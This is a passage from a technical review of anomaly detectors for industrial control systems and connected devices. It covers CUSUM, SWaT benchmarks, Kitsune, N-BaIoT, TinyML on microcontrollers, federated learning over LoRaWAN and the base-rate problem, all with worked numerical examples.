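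Here r_t is the residual at time t, and b is an allowance for ordinary error. The detector raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold, tau. Residuals smaller than b reduce S_t towards zero, so harmless noise doesn't build up. Residuals that stay above b keep increasing S_t, even if each is too small to raise an alarm on its own.

### A worked example

Suppose a tank has an area of 1.5 square metres, takes in 2.4 cubic metres of water an hour and releases 1.8. It gains 0.6 cubic metres an hour, so the level should rise by 0.4 metres an hour, or 6.67 millimetres a minute. An attacker holds the reported level at 600 millimetres. Each minute, the detector adds 6.67 millimetres to the last reported level and compares the result with the new report. The allowance b is 2 millimetres and tau is 30 millimetres.

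| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level (mm) | 606.7 | 613.3 | 620.0 | 626.7 | 633.3 | 640.0 | 646.7 |
| Reported level (mm) | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Predicted level (mm) | 606.7 | 606.7 | 606.7 | 606.7 | 606.7 | 606.7 | 606.7 |
| Size of residual (mm) | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| S (mm) | 4.67 | 9.33 | 14.00 | 18.67 | 23.33 | 28.00 | 32.67 |

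The total grows by 4.67 millimetres a minute and passes 30 in the seventh minute, when the water is 47 millimetres higher than the screen shows. A stateless test with a threshold of 10 millimetres would never raise an alarm, because no single residual reaches it.

The detector could react faster if it kept its own running estimate of the level instead of predicting from the last reported one. The residuals would then grow each minute, to 6.67, 13.33 and 20 millimetres, and the alarm would come in the third minute. But errors in the flow meters would also accumulate, which does not happen when each prediction starts from the last reported level. If the inflow meter read 2% too high, the estimate would drift by 0.53 millimetres a minute, and the same settings would cause a false alarm after 14 minutes.

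The allowance also lets small, steady errors go undetected. If a false reading departs from the prediction by 1.9 millimetres a minute, S stays at zero, yet after an hour the displayed value is wrong by 114 millimetres. Reducing b would expose smaller errors, but ordinary noise would then start to accumulate in S.

Engineers often choose b and tau by trial. *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025), a study of water networks, adjusted both on historical data until the false-alarm rate was acceptable. In *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017), Murguia and Ruths derived a method for tuning the procedure to a desired false-alarm rate when engineers know the plant's equations. GeCo sets b to the average residual during training plus one standard deviation. It sets tau to the largest total reached in training multiplied by a safety factor, and Wolsing and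 colleagues recommend starting with a factor of about 1.5.

When the total S is large, the alarm can stay on long after an attack ends. With the settings in the example, S falls by at most 2 millimetres a minute, so it would take more than two hours to drop from 280 to 30. GeCo limits how far S can rise above tau, and the method in the 2019 paper resets it to zero after each alarm.

CUSUM has also detected some attacks on the live SWaT plant. *Time Constant* (2024) used it to check how pumps, valves and the water respond when equipment switches on or off. The detector caught at least 80% of cases for four types of attack, all of which involved switching, and did less well on the others.

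### A neural network against a one-class SVM in 2017

An early study of the whole SWaT plant, *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Inoue, Yamagata and colleagues, 2017), compared an LSTM-based network with a one-class SVM. The network estimated the probability of each actuator position and sensor value given everything before it, and less probable readings received higher anomaly scores. The SVM took windows of four consecutive readings as input.

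| | Neural network | One-class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.3% | 92.5% |
| Recall | 67.8% | 69.9% |
| F1 | 80.3% | 79.6% |
| Attacks with at least one alarm | 13 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Training time | About two weeks | 30 minutes |
| Time to score the four days of attacks | About 8 hours | About 10 minutes |

Both methods had a recall of nearly 70%, but the network missed 23 of the 36 attacks completely. Recall here is the share of attack time that a method flagged, and both methods flagged most of one attack that lasted about ten of the roughly 15 hours under attack. The SVM detected 20 attacks, but in several of them it flagged less than 4% of the attack's duration.

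Both detectors usually caught a sensor that reported a false constant, such as a flow of zero, but neither caught the level that crept up by 1 millimetre a second, and both missed most attacks that only moved a valve or pump. Inoue and colleagues suggested that a detector might need to account for the controllers' logic to recognise a valve that opens at the wrong moment. The SVM raised false alarms on about 0.8% of normal windows, which would be roughly 690 a day at one window per second. Abrupt but normal changes in the readings seemed to cause many of them.

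The F1 scores for both methods are probably optimistic, because the researchers used the attack recording to choose settings. They also scaled the SVM's test data by the average and spread of the whole test recording, which a live monitor would not have. When the scaling was based on the training data instead, the SVM's F1 fell to between 20% and 30%.

Goh, Adepu and two other researchers used a different LSTM network and kept a cumulative sum of each sensor's prediction errors. Inoue and colleagues report that this detector detected nine of the ten attacks on SWaT's first stage, with four false alarms. Monitoring one stage is easier than monitoring all six, but the result suggests that how a detector uses prediction errors can matter as much as the network that produces them.

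### Newer comparisons

A comparison by Wolsing and colleagues supports this. They ran GeCo and five earlier detectors in the same software framework on four datasets, and also tested the 33 expert rules on SWaT. The table shows the results for SWaT, where a false alarm is one continuous alert at least 60 seconds away from any attack.

| Detector | What it uses | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
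| GeCo | An equation for each reading, with CUSUM | 86% | 4 |
| Invariant | Rules found automatically in the data | 86% | 182 |
| SIMPLE | Four simple checks | 75% | 18 |
| Seq2SeqNN | A neural network that predicts readings | 75% | 36 |
| TABOR | Timed sequences of states and a Bayesian network | 56% | 27 |
| Expert rules | 33 rules written by hand | 53% | 3 |
| PASAD | A matrix method related to PCA | 44% | 14 |

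GeCo also caught the slowly rising level reading that both of Inoue's methods missed. An inflow of 2.4 cubic metres an hour can raise the water in that tank by only about 0.46 millimetres a second, so a reported rise of 1 millimetre a second contradicts the equation, and CUSUM adds up the difference over time. The four simple checks matched the neural network's detection rate with half as many false alarms.

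GeCo's inventors ran this comparison and tuned two of GeCo's settings separately for each dataset. Their version of the neural network also did somewhat worse than the originally published result of 81% of attacks detected and 20 false alarms, though GeCo would still lead with those figures. GeCo's main practical drawback is training time, because it tries so many combinations of readings. Training took 15 hours on a large server for SWaT, and 47 days for WADI, a water distribution testbed with more than twice as many readings.

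Shi and colleagues compared GeCo with two graph networks, a transformer and a network combined with a Bayesian filter, which updates an estimate of the plant's state after every reading. They credited detectors only for the attack moments they flagged, whereas some studies count a whole attack as detected after one alarm. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random attack moment higher than a random normal one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. HAI is a testbed for power generation.

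| Detector | SWaT | WADI | HAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN (graph network) | 0.814 | 0.450 | 0.889 |
| FuSAGNet (graph network) | 0.848 | 0.458 | 0.897 |
| TranAD (transformer) | 0.428 | 0.583 | 0.907 |
| NSIBF (network with a Bayesian filter) | 0.836 | 0.886 | 0.838 |
| GeCo (equations) | 0.887 | 0.675 | 0.865 |

No detector was best on all three. The transformer did best on HAI but worse than guessing on SWaT. Shi and colleagues replaced each detector's own score with the Mahalanobis distance, so these figures do not rank the detectors as originally designed. They do show how much the same model's performance can vary between plants.

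The false alarms are more troubling. Shi and colleagues set each detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of normal training data, which should flag about 1% of normal moments. On the SWaT test recording, four detectors flagged about 80% of normal moments, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. Two of those four still ranked attacks well, with AUCs above 0.81, and updating them barely changed those scores, so their main problem was the threshold. The plant's normal readings had shifted between the training and test recordings. GeCo may have coped better because it predicts only a small step from the last reading, but the researchers did not establish the cause.

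Updating the model of normal residuals with data from the past 12 hours raised the AUC of three detectors on WADI by 0.20 to 0.34. On SWaT, however, updating could also make part of the ten-hour attack look normal. Updating only where residuals had been persistently high worked best, with an average AUC of 0.809 across all the tests, compared with 0.759 for constant updating and 0.751 for no updating.

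Predicting normal behaviour more accurately doesn't guarantee better detection either. When Shi and colleagues reduced one graph network's error on normal data by 27%, its ability to separate attacks improved or worsened depending on how they recalibrated the residuals. Inoue and colleagues had seen something similar nine years earlier, when their network reached almost its best F1 after one pass through the training data. A network that predicts everything more accurately may also predict attacks more accurately, which shrinks the residuals used to detect them.

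Blakely tested 11 detectors on 143 channels of data from a facility that circulates liquid sodium, allowing each a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The attacks were artificial changes to recorded data that stayed within each channel's normal limits. For seven of the nine types of attack, the best of four classical methods (the two PCA scores, an isolation forest and a detector of sudden changes) flagged every altered reading. The better of the two neural methods (an autoencoder and an LSTM) never flagged more than 12% of them. The neural methods did far better on a simulated chemical plant, where they flagged at least 90% of altered readings for two of seven types of attack.

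The comparison favours the classical group because it uses the best of four classical methods but the best of only two from the other group. Blakely also did not tune any detector to a particular attack or plant, and the sodium facility ran steadily almost all the time. Blakely expects neural networks to do better in plants that often start up, shut down or change products, because a fixed pattern describes such plants poorly. For steady plants, the result is a strong reason to try PCA before anything more complex.

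*Can Tree Based Approaches Surpass Deep Learning in Anomaly Detection?* (Sarkar, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) also found that deep networks had no consistent advantage across 73 multivariate datasets, most of them not industrial. On all six SWaT datasets in the study, one type of network labelled every reading an anomaly, so it had perfect recall but could not distinguish anomalies from normal readings.

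Blakely's results also show how a detector's scoring rule can make it miss certain attacks. The detector of sudden changes scored exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, when an attack shifted readings by a constant amount, because the differences between consecutive readings stayed the same. It did slightly worse than guessing on sensors frozen at a false value, because a frozen sensor has no noise and its readings therefore change less than a healthy sensor's. PCA separated those frozen readings perfectly. Operators who combine detectors should therefore choose ones that measure different things, even if one of them has a lower average score.

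At Blakely's false-alarm limit, every family had a detection rate of zero for replay attacks on both plants. In a replay attack, the attacker replaces current readings with an earlier stretch of genuine ones. The replayed readings are normal by definition, so a detector has to detect that they don't fit the present moment.

These comparisons also assume that the normal recording contains no attacks. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* tests this assumption by adding attack data to the training set.

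### Why a fault can look like an attack

The flat reading in the worked example has at least two innocent explanations. The level sensor may be stuck at 600 millimetres, or the tank may be leaking 0.6 cubic metres an hour, exactly the amount that should be raising the level. In both cases the detector receives the same numbers as in the attack, so it calculates the same residuals and raises the alarm in the seventh minute. Even a better model of the tank could not tell the three apart from these numbers.

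More evidence can help distinguish a leak from a stuck sensor or a falsified reading. A second level sensor would also stay flat if the tank were leaking, but would show a rise if the first sensor were stuck or its reading falsified. If it shows a rise, someone could check the display on the first sensor. If that display shows the true level while the control room sees 600, the number changed on the way to the control room. If the display also shows 600, the sensor is probably broken, although someone may have tampered with it. Network records can also reveal signs of tampering, such as an unknown computer between the sensor and the PLC.

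A monitor can shorten this search by showing which reading differed from its predicted value. In Wolsing and colleagues' tests, GeCo's alarms usually pointed to the attacked reading or one directly connected to it. In interviews, six industrial engineers then examined GeCo's alarms for three real SWaT attacks and one false alarm. Between them, they misinterpreted only one of the 18 attack cases, and they suggested checks such as measuring the real water level or switching a pump to see whether the reading responded. Only three of the six recognised the false alarm. None of the cases involved a broken sensor, so the interviews don't show whether engineers could tell one from an attack.

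## How can devices with little memory and power be monitored?

GeCo took 15 hours on a large server to learn the SWaT plant, so training it on a device as small as a doorbell is impractical. *TinyML for On-Device and Edge Analytics in Wireless Networks* (Raghuwanshi, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 250 billion microcontrollers, small chips that combine a processor with memory, are in use worldwide. Many have less memory than a phone photo takes up. An engineer can either run the monitor on a larger machine nearby, such as a gateway, or shrink it to fit on the chip. Researchers working on attack detection have mostly put it on the gateway.

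### Device, gateway or cloud

| Place | What the monitor can see | Main cost | If an attacker controls that machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | The device's own readings, power use and software | The device's memory and energy | The attacker can stop the monitor or forge its reports |
| Gateway | Sizes, times and addresses of messages that pass through it | A computer fast enough to keep up with the traffic | Every device behind the gateway loses its protection |
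| Cloud | Data from many homes or plants | Bandwidth, delay and privacy | The attacker can suppress alarms at many sites |

A monitor that runs on the device can use readings the device never transmits, such as the current a motor draws, and it keeps working when the connection fails. But it uses memory and battery power that the device needs for its main job.

Encryption hides the contents of messages from a monitor at a gateway, but not their sizes, times and addresses, which are often enough for monitoring. Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Kitsune* that a detector at the internet connection misses malicious traffic between machines on the same network. An intruder who enters through a television box and then attacks a camera on that network may therefore go unnoticed.

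A cloud service has far more computing power, but the device has to send it the data. Raghuwanshi and colleagues describe the choice between analysing data locally or in the cloud as weighing the energy, memory and processing that local analysis needs against the radio energy, bandwidth and delay of sending the data.

Most research on gateway monitors assumes that the gateway is safe. *DÏoT* (Nguyen, Marchal and colleagues, 2018) states this assumption and suggests remote attestation, in which secure hardware proves to an outside computer that the gateway is running the right software. *Provenance, Not Behaviour* (Galal, 2026) also treats a farm's gateway as trusted. This is a strong assumption for homes, because the gateway there is usually the router, and botnets have hijacked routers since Mirai. One of the five devices that Nguyen and colleagues infected with Mirai for their tests was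 a router.

### How Kitsune monitors traffic

Kitsune is a program that runs on a network's gateway and learns the network's normal traffic without labelled examples of attacks. It processes packets one at a time and discards each one afterwards, so it never has to store a recording of the traffic.

A single packet reveals little. A request to open a connection may be ordinary, or it may be one of millions in a flood. Kitsune therefore describes each packet by the recent traffic around it, using running statistics that fade with time. For a stream of values such as packet sizes, it stores a weight w, the sum of the values LS and the sum of their squares SS. The mean is LS / w, and the variance is SS / w − (LS / w)². Before adding a new value, Kitsune multiplies all three numbers by

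2^(−λt)

where t is the time in seconds since the last packet and λ sets how fast old traffic fades. Suppose λ is 1 and a camera sends a packet of 100 bytes, then one of 400 bytes a second later. The first packet's weight has halved by then, so w is 1.5, LS is 50 + 400 = 450, and the mean is 300 bytes. An ordinary average would be 250.

Kitsune calculates 23 such statistics for every packet. They cover packet sizes, packet counts and the gaps between packets, both for everything the sender has transmitted and for its exchanges with the packet's receiver. Kitsune calculates each statistic at five fading rates, which correspond to periods from a tenth of a second to a minute, so each packet has 115 features.

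Kitsune next groups features that rise and fall together, such as the average packet size over ten seconds and over a minute. During a first learning period, it measures the correlation between every pair of features, then joins the most similar ones into groups of no more than a limit the user sets, for example ten.

Each group has its own small autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the features in that group. This takes much less arithmetic than using one large autoencoder. A single autoencoder for all 115 features, with a middle layer three-quarters as wide as its input, has about 20,000 connections, while twelve autoencoders with at most ten inputs each have about 1,800 in total.

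A final autoencoder takes the reconstruction errors of all the small autoencoders as its input and learns what they normally look like together, including the usual background noise. Its own reconstruction error is the final score. If two errors have always risen at the same time, one rising alone can produce a high score even if neither is large. A simple threshold is the highest score from the training period.

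Mirsky and colleagues tested Kitsune on a network of eight surveillance cameras and on a Wi-Fi network with nine IoT devices and three PCs. The attacks included network scans, floods, a false video clip inserted into a live stream, and a real Mirai infection. Training periods lasted 8 to 52 minutes. Kitsune did better than two other methods that learn from traffic as it arrives, and came close to methods that could store the recorded traffic and reread it. It also detected a hidden wiretap on a cable, because the extra hardware changed the timing of the packets.

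A Raspberry Pi 3B, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card, could run Kitsune on one processor core. It handled about 1,000 packets a second with a single large autoencoder and about 5,400 with 35 small ones. The cameras in the test each sent between 195 and 350 packets a second, so eight of them would produce about 2,300, which the small autoencoders could handle but the single large one could not. The Raspberry Pi has one gigabyte of working memory, about 100,000 times as much as a Class 1 device, so Kitsune should run on a gateway rather than on a sensor.

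Kitsune's false alarms need further processing because it scores every packet. Mirsky and colleagues compared detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which with eight cameras means more than two wrongly flagged packets a second. An attacker can also fill Kitsune's memory by sending packets from random addresses, because the program stores statistics for each pair of communicating addresses, at about 1,000 pairs per megabyte. Mirsky and colleagues recommend capping the number of stored pairs and regularly deleting those whose statistics have faded.

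### One model for each device

N-BaIoT, another system from 2018, uses similar features but trains a separate autoencoder for each device. Its developers recorded traffic from nine commercial devices, including doorbells, a thermostat, baby monitors and security cameras, first in normal use and then after infecting them with Mirai and a similar program called Bashlite. A model trained on a single device can learn a much narrower definition of normal traffic, because traffic that is ordinary for a camera, such as a long outgoing video stream, would be very strange for a thermostat.

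A monitor can flag every new pattern on most connected devices because they do few things. A smart plug switches on, switches off and reports how much power it has supplied. Mainuddin, Duan and Dong (2024), in *Detecting Compromised IoT Devices Using Autoencoders with Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, add that people rarely interact with such a device after setting it up. A laptop's owner installs programs, visits new websites and joins video calls, so the same monitor would raise many false alarms there.

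Nguyen and colleagues built a system with a separate model for each type of device. It raised no false alarms during a week of normal use in homes with 14 devices. When they trained a single model for all types instead, it caught slightly more attack traffic, 97.2% rather than 95.6%, but wrongly flagged 0.67% of normal traffic windows, which would be about eight false alarms a day. However, using separate models requires somebody to identify each device and maintain a model for its type, which becomes harder as the number of products grows.

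Even simple devices are not perfectly predictable. Meidan, Avraham and colleagues (2023) note in *CADeSH* that two identical devices can produce different traffic because their owners use them differently. A webcam may zoom only a few times a year, and motion detectors send more alerts when a family is at home for the holidays. A model trained in one home can mistake such events for attacks.

One study pooled traffic records from eight identical devices on different networks over 21 days. An autoencoder first separates common traffic from rare traffic, and a clustering method then checks whether the rare traffic resembles harmless traffic seen elsewhere. For example, a streaming device contacting an unfamiliar address is less suspicious if other devices of the same model have recently contacted it too. The system wrongly flagged 1.4% of normal traffic in a laboratory whose data it had not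 been trained on. The test covered only one product and two kinds of attack. The method also requires homes to send their traffic records to a central server.

### Waiting for more evidence

A monitor can also reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious observations before raising an alarm. N-BaIoT takes a majority vote over a fixed number of observations, which ranged from 20 to 82 depending on the device in tests by Mainuddin and colleagues. Their own system, CUMAD, uses a sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method from quality control that stops collecting observations as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide.

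The autoencoder first labels each observation normal or anomalous. The test then compares two hypotheses. If the device is healthy, a share θ₀ of its observations should look anomalous; if it is infected, a larger share θ₁ should. The test keeps a running total Λ, which starts at zero:

- After an anomalous observation, it adds ln(θ₁ / θ₀).
- After a normal observation, it adds ln((1 − θ₁) / (1 − θ₀)), which is negative.
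- It raises an alarm when Λ reaches ln((1 − β) / α), and starts again from zero when Λ falls to ln(β / (1 − α)).

Here α and β are the rates of false alarms and missed infections that the user will accept. Mainuddin and colleagues set θ₀ to 0.2, θ₁ to 0.8, and α and β to 0.01. An anomalous observation then adds 1.39, a normal one subtracts 1.39, and the limits are 4.60 and −4.60. The alarm therefore comes when anomalous observations outnumber normal ones by four. Like CUSUM, the test adds up evidence from observations that would each be too weak alone.

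On seven of the N-BaIoT devices, CUMAD reduced the average false-positive rate from about 3.6% for the autoencoder alone to about 0.5%. It needed an average of four to six observations to detect an infection, far fewer than the fixed windows required.

If the autoencoder's mistakes were independent, the improvement would have been much greater. On the worst device, it wrongly flagged 11.2% of normal observations. With independent mistakes at that rate, observations flagged as anomalous would outnumber those judged normal by four in only about one test in 3,900, yet CUMAD's measured false-positive rates reached 2.1%. The mistakes probably come in runs because each observation summarises up to a minute of traffic, so neighbouring observations describe nearly the same packets.

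N-BaIoT's vote was slower than CUMAD's but more accurate on all seven devices. On one security camera, CUMAD's recall of 100% and F1 of 95.8% imply that about 8% of its alarms were false, even though half of the test data came from attacks. In a home where attacks are rare, false alarms would easily outnumber real ones. When a device is flooding a website, deciding after five observations instead of 50 saves very little time, so many owners would be better off with the slower method.

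### Making a model smaller

Where there is no gateway, or the useful signal exists only inside the device, the monitor has to fit on the chip. Raghuwanshi and colleagues list four common ways to shrink a neural network:

- **Quantisation** stores each weight in fewer bits. Using 8 bits instead of 32 cuts the storage to a quarter.
- **Pruning** removes connections that contribute little.
- **Distillation** trains a small network to imitate a larger one.
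- **Low-rank decomposition** replaces a large table of weights with two thin ones. A table of 640 by 128 has 81,920 weights, while two tables of 640 by 8 and 8 by 128 have 6,144.

These methods can reduce accuracy. Angioli, Persson and colleagues (2026), in *Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained Devices with Reservoir Computing*, compared two versions of an autoencoder that detects machine faults from sound. The version with 32-bit weights had an AUC of 0.903, and the one with 8-bit weights had 0.860.

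Choosing a simpler method from the start can save more than compressing a complicated one. Galal measured models that classify farm network traffic as normal or hostile. A decision tree took up 21 kibibytes and made a decision in 40 microseconds. A random forest, which combines many such trees, took up about 3,560 kibibytes and needed 13.7 milliseconds. At that speed it could make 73 decisions a second, too few to keep up with one of the cameras in Kitsune's test. The two models were equally accurate on traffic from the same recordings, though this is weak evidence of how they would perform on a new network.

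Simple statistical checks, such as moving averages, need even less memory: under 10 kilobytes, according to *Real-Time Machine Learning for Embedded Anomaly Detection* (Benmachiche, Rais and Slimi, 2025). The paper also cites an isolation forest that runs in under 160 kilobytes. It describes cascades, in which a simple check runs all the time and activates a larger model only when it detects something unusual. A cascade saves battery power, but the larger model never examines an attack that the simple check misses.

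### Measurements on microcontrollers

Two groups published detailed measurements from real microcontrollers in 2026. Neither tested its detector on attacks.

| Study and method | What it detects | Size of the test | Permanent storage | Time per decision | Energy per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albaiz and Amsaad: z-scores | Unusual behaviour of a fridge | One fridge for 14 days, with a few induced events | 63 KB (whole program) | 0.02–0.04 ms | – |
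| Angioli and colleagues: reservoir, 32 inputs | Faults in toy cars | 248 sound recordings | 24 KB | 0.32 ms | 24 µJ |
| Angioli and colleagues: reservoir, 640 inputs | Faults in toy cars | 248 sound recordings | 176 KB | 3.55 ms | 264 µJ |
| Angioli and colleagues: 8-bit autoencoder, 640 inputs | Faults in toy cars | 248 sound recordings | 270 KB | 24.51 ms | 1,828 µJ |

Albaiz and Amsaad (2026), in *Fully Autonomous Z-Score—Based TinyML Anomaly Detection on Resource-Constrained MCUs*, attached a current sensor to a small household fridge. A microcontroller calculates a z-score for each of five features, including the current and how long the compressor has been running. A z-score is the difference between a value and its normal mean, divided by its normal standard deviation. The microcontroller averages the absolute values of the five scores and flags the fridge when the average exceeds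 2.5. It learned the means and standard deviations by itself, without a computer or a network connection.

The program used 3.3 kilobytes of working memory. Under the limits in the internet standards draft, it would fit on a Class 1 device but take up more than half the space for program code. It detected every induced event, including a changed thermostat setting and two periods with the door open, and raised no false alarms.

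That perfect score comes from a handful of events, and Albaiz and Amsaad chose the threshold after seeing how far apart the normal and abnormal cycles were. Averaging can also hide a large change in one feature. If the compressor's running time were ten standard deviations from normal and the other four features were each half a standard deviation away, the average would be 2.4, and the chip would not flag it. A separate rule that didn't use z-scores caught the power failures in the test by raising an alarm whenever the compressor had been off for about an hour.

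Because the chip measures the power cable, malware on a smart appliance could not switch the chip off or falsify its readings. The experiment did not test whether a hijacked camera or fridge would draw noticeably more current.

Angioli and colleagues used a reservoir, a recurrent network whose connections are random and fixed. Training only records how the network's internal state normally varies. The anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance between the current state and the normal ones. Training took two seconds on a desktop processor, compared with 35 minutes for the autoencoder.

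Most of the saving in storage came from using fewer inputs. The reservoir has 64 units, and each needs one weight for every input. These weights take up 160 kilobytes with 640 inputs but only 8 kilobytes with 32. The description of the normal states takes up another 16 kilobytes in both cases. The autoencoder needs 640 inputs because it has no memory and must receive five moments of sound at once. The reservoir retains traces of earlier sound, so it can work with one moment at a time.

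A new piece of sound arrives every 32 milliseconds, and at that pace the autoencoder would use about 57 milliwatts on average and the smallest reservoir about 0.75 milliwatts. Two AA batteries hold roughly 27,000 joules, enough to run the autoencoder for less than six days or the reservoir for more than a year.

A real device would use more energy than Angioli and colleagues calculated, because their figure leaves out the microphone and the conversion of sound into features, which they ran on another computer. They also based the figure on the chip's datasheet instead of measuring it. The AUCs of the smallest reservoir (0.869) and the autoencoder (0.860) are too close to rank the two on 248 recordings, so the reservoir's advantage is that it uses fewer resources.

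A reservoir or a set of z-scores could in principle score packet counts instead of sounds. But an attacker, unlike a worn bearing, may try to avoid detection. Benmachiche and colleagues found that research on small detectors had almost entirely neglected this problem. They also found no standard test that measures accuracy together with delay, memory and energy.

### Learning together without sharing data

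A single home produces little traffic to learn from. Pooling raw data from many homes solves that but exposes when people are at home and what they do there. Federated learning is a compromise in which each site trains on its own data and sends only the trained model.

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, designed for mobile phones. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each one trains its copy for several passes over its own data and returns the new weights. The server then averages them, giving more influence to participants with more data:

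w = (n₁ / n) × w₁ + (n₂ / n) × w₂ + … + (n_K / n) × w_K

Here w_k is the set of weights from participant k, n_k is its number of training examples, and n is the total number of examples. Suppose three gateways have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and their values for one weight are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. The new shared value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.44. The server then sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins.

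Two neural networks can solve the same task with completely different weights, so averaging their weights may not produce a useful network. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own small set of examples. The average was useless when the networks had started from different random weights, but better than either network when they had started from the same weights. Federated averaging therefore gives every participant the same model at the start of each round.

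Participants make several passes of local training before sending each update to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer communication rounds this way than with a simpler scheme in which participants send an update after every training step.

Keeping the data local reduces the risk to privacy but doesn't remove it, because the weights can still reveal something about the training data. The server also relies on what participants send, so a malicious one could corrupt the shared model.

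### DÏoT

Nguyen and colleagues used federated averaging in DÏoT, which they describe as the first system to apply federated learning to anomaly-based intrusion detection. A home's gateway identifies each device's type and downloads the shared model for that type. It then retrains the model on local traffic and returns the weights to a central service.

DÏoT treats traffic somewhat like a language, turning each packet into a symbol based on seven properties, such as its direction, its length and the time since the previous packet. A recurrent network then estimates the probability of each symbol given the 20 before it. A packet counts as anomalous if its probability is below 1%, and the gateway raises an alarm when more than half of 250 consecutive packets are anomalous.

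On the five devices infected with Mirai, DÏoT flagged 95.6% of the attack windows, after 257 milliseconds on average. It usually detected the preparations for an infection after 223 packets, while Mirai needed about 900 to complete them, so a gateway could in principle block the infection. When infected devices were only waiting for commands, DÏoT flagged only a third of the windows. These devices sent one packet every 20 seconds, so filling a window of 250 packets took more than an hour.

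Federated training reduced accuracy only slightly. A model trained on all the data in one place flagged 95.6% of attack windows, and one trained by 15 participants flagged 94.1%. Neither raised a false alarm. But Nguyen and colleagues created the participants by dividing one dataset at random, so they all had similar data. Real homes would differ more because of the rarely used functions and household habits that troubled Meidan and colleagues.

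The gateway also needs a fairly strong processor. On a laptop without a graphics card, the neural network took 0.59 milliseconds per packet, so it could process at most about 1,700 packets a second. One device taking part in a Mirai flood sent about 1,400 packets a second. A cheap router could fall behind during an attack.

DÏoT also assumes that manufacturers don't sell devices that are already infected, but the television boxes were sold with a backdoor installed at the factory. Federated learning could worsen this problem, because every home with the same box would contribute the same backdoor traffic to the shared model.

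### The cost of sending updates by radio

A home gateway can send its model's weights over broadband in seconds, but remote farms and pipelines often have much slower links. LoRaWAN, a radio system that lets battery-powered sensors communicate over several kilometres, carries about 5,470 bits a second at its fastest common setting, which Galal used.

Galal, whose paper mainly audits a widely used dataset, calculated how long federated training would occupy such a link. The model has 28,450 weights, and five participants take part for 20 rounds. The published times correspond to 32 bits per weight:

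- One update: 28,450 × 32 = 910,400 bits
- Five updates: 5 × 910,400 = 4,552,000 bits
- One round: 4,552,000 / 5,470 = 832 seconds, or about 14 minutes
- Twenty rounds: 20 × 832 = 16,640 seconds, or about 4.6 hours

The calculation assumes that the participants take turns on one link, and it counts only the weights. The real time would be longer. A LoRaWAN message carries at most a couple of hundred bytes, so each update needs about 500 messages, each with its own header, and the radio must resend any that are lost. The server also has to send the averaged model back.

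Radio rules are a tighter limit. In much of Europe, a LoRaWAN device may transmit only about 1% of the time. Each participant in Galal's example has to transmit for 55 minutes in total, which would take nearly four days under that rule.

Galal concludes that federated learning in this form cannot work over LoRaWAN. That seems right for this model and these settings, but the 4.6 hours depends heavily on choices an engineer can change. Storing weights in 8 bits would cut it to about 70 minutes. Using fewer participants and rounds also helps. With three farms participating, the model was close to its final accuracy after eight rounds, which would take 67 minutes even with 32-bit weights. A faster radio connection helps most. The original 20 rounds would take about six minutes over NB-IoT, a mobile network service for small devices, and about 18 seconds over rural 4G.

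In Galal's tests, differences between participants' data, a major concern in federated learning research, mattered far less than the radio. Giving each participant only one type of device lowered the average of the F1 scores for normal and attack traffic by just 0.0037.

Slow sensors may transmit fewer bytes by sending their data than by sending model updates. Twenty updates from one participant amount to about 2.3 million bytes, which a soil sensor reporting 20 bytes a minute would take 79 days to produce. Galal's model examines network packets, which are far too numerous to send over such a link, but a farm that only wants to check its soil readings can transmit them as usual and train the model elsewhere.

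## Do reported detection rates hold outside the laboratory?

Most of the detection rates given so far come from laboratory recordings that contain many attacks. Attacks are rare in a working plant, so operators mostly see false alarms. A monitor that checks one reading a second with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 86 false alarms a day. If an engineer spends ten minutes on each, that is more than 14 hours of work.

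### Rare attacks

A formula gives the effect of rare attacks on precision, which the water-tank example illustrated. For a recall r, a false-alarm rate f and a share p of readings that fall within an attack:

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p))

Suppose a plant records one reading per second and suffers one ten-minute attack a year. The attack covers 600 of about 31.5 million readings. A monitor that flags all 600, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, also flags about 31,500 normal readings, so fewer than 2% of its alarms are real. Recall is already 100%, so improving that share requires a lower false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, the rate would have to fall to about one in 53,000.

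Ignoring this effect is called the base-rate fallacy. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper from 2000 on the fallacy and notes that the problem persists with deep learning.

False alarms often come in runs, and an operator who treats each run as one event has fewer than 86 to examine. The comparison in which GeCo raised four false alarms on SWaT counted them this way. A control room could probably handle four in four days, although SWaT is much smaller than most plants.

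### A dataset that gave away the answers

Many researchers test monitors for connected devices on Edge-IIoTset, a 2022 collection of traffic from a laboratory network with real sensors and 14 kinds of attack. Published detectors often exceed 99% accuracy on it. Galal set out to build a farm monitor with this dataset and found that a model could score perfectly without learning anything about attacks.

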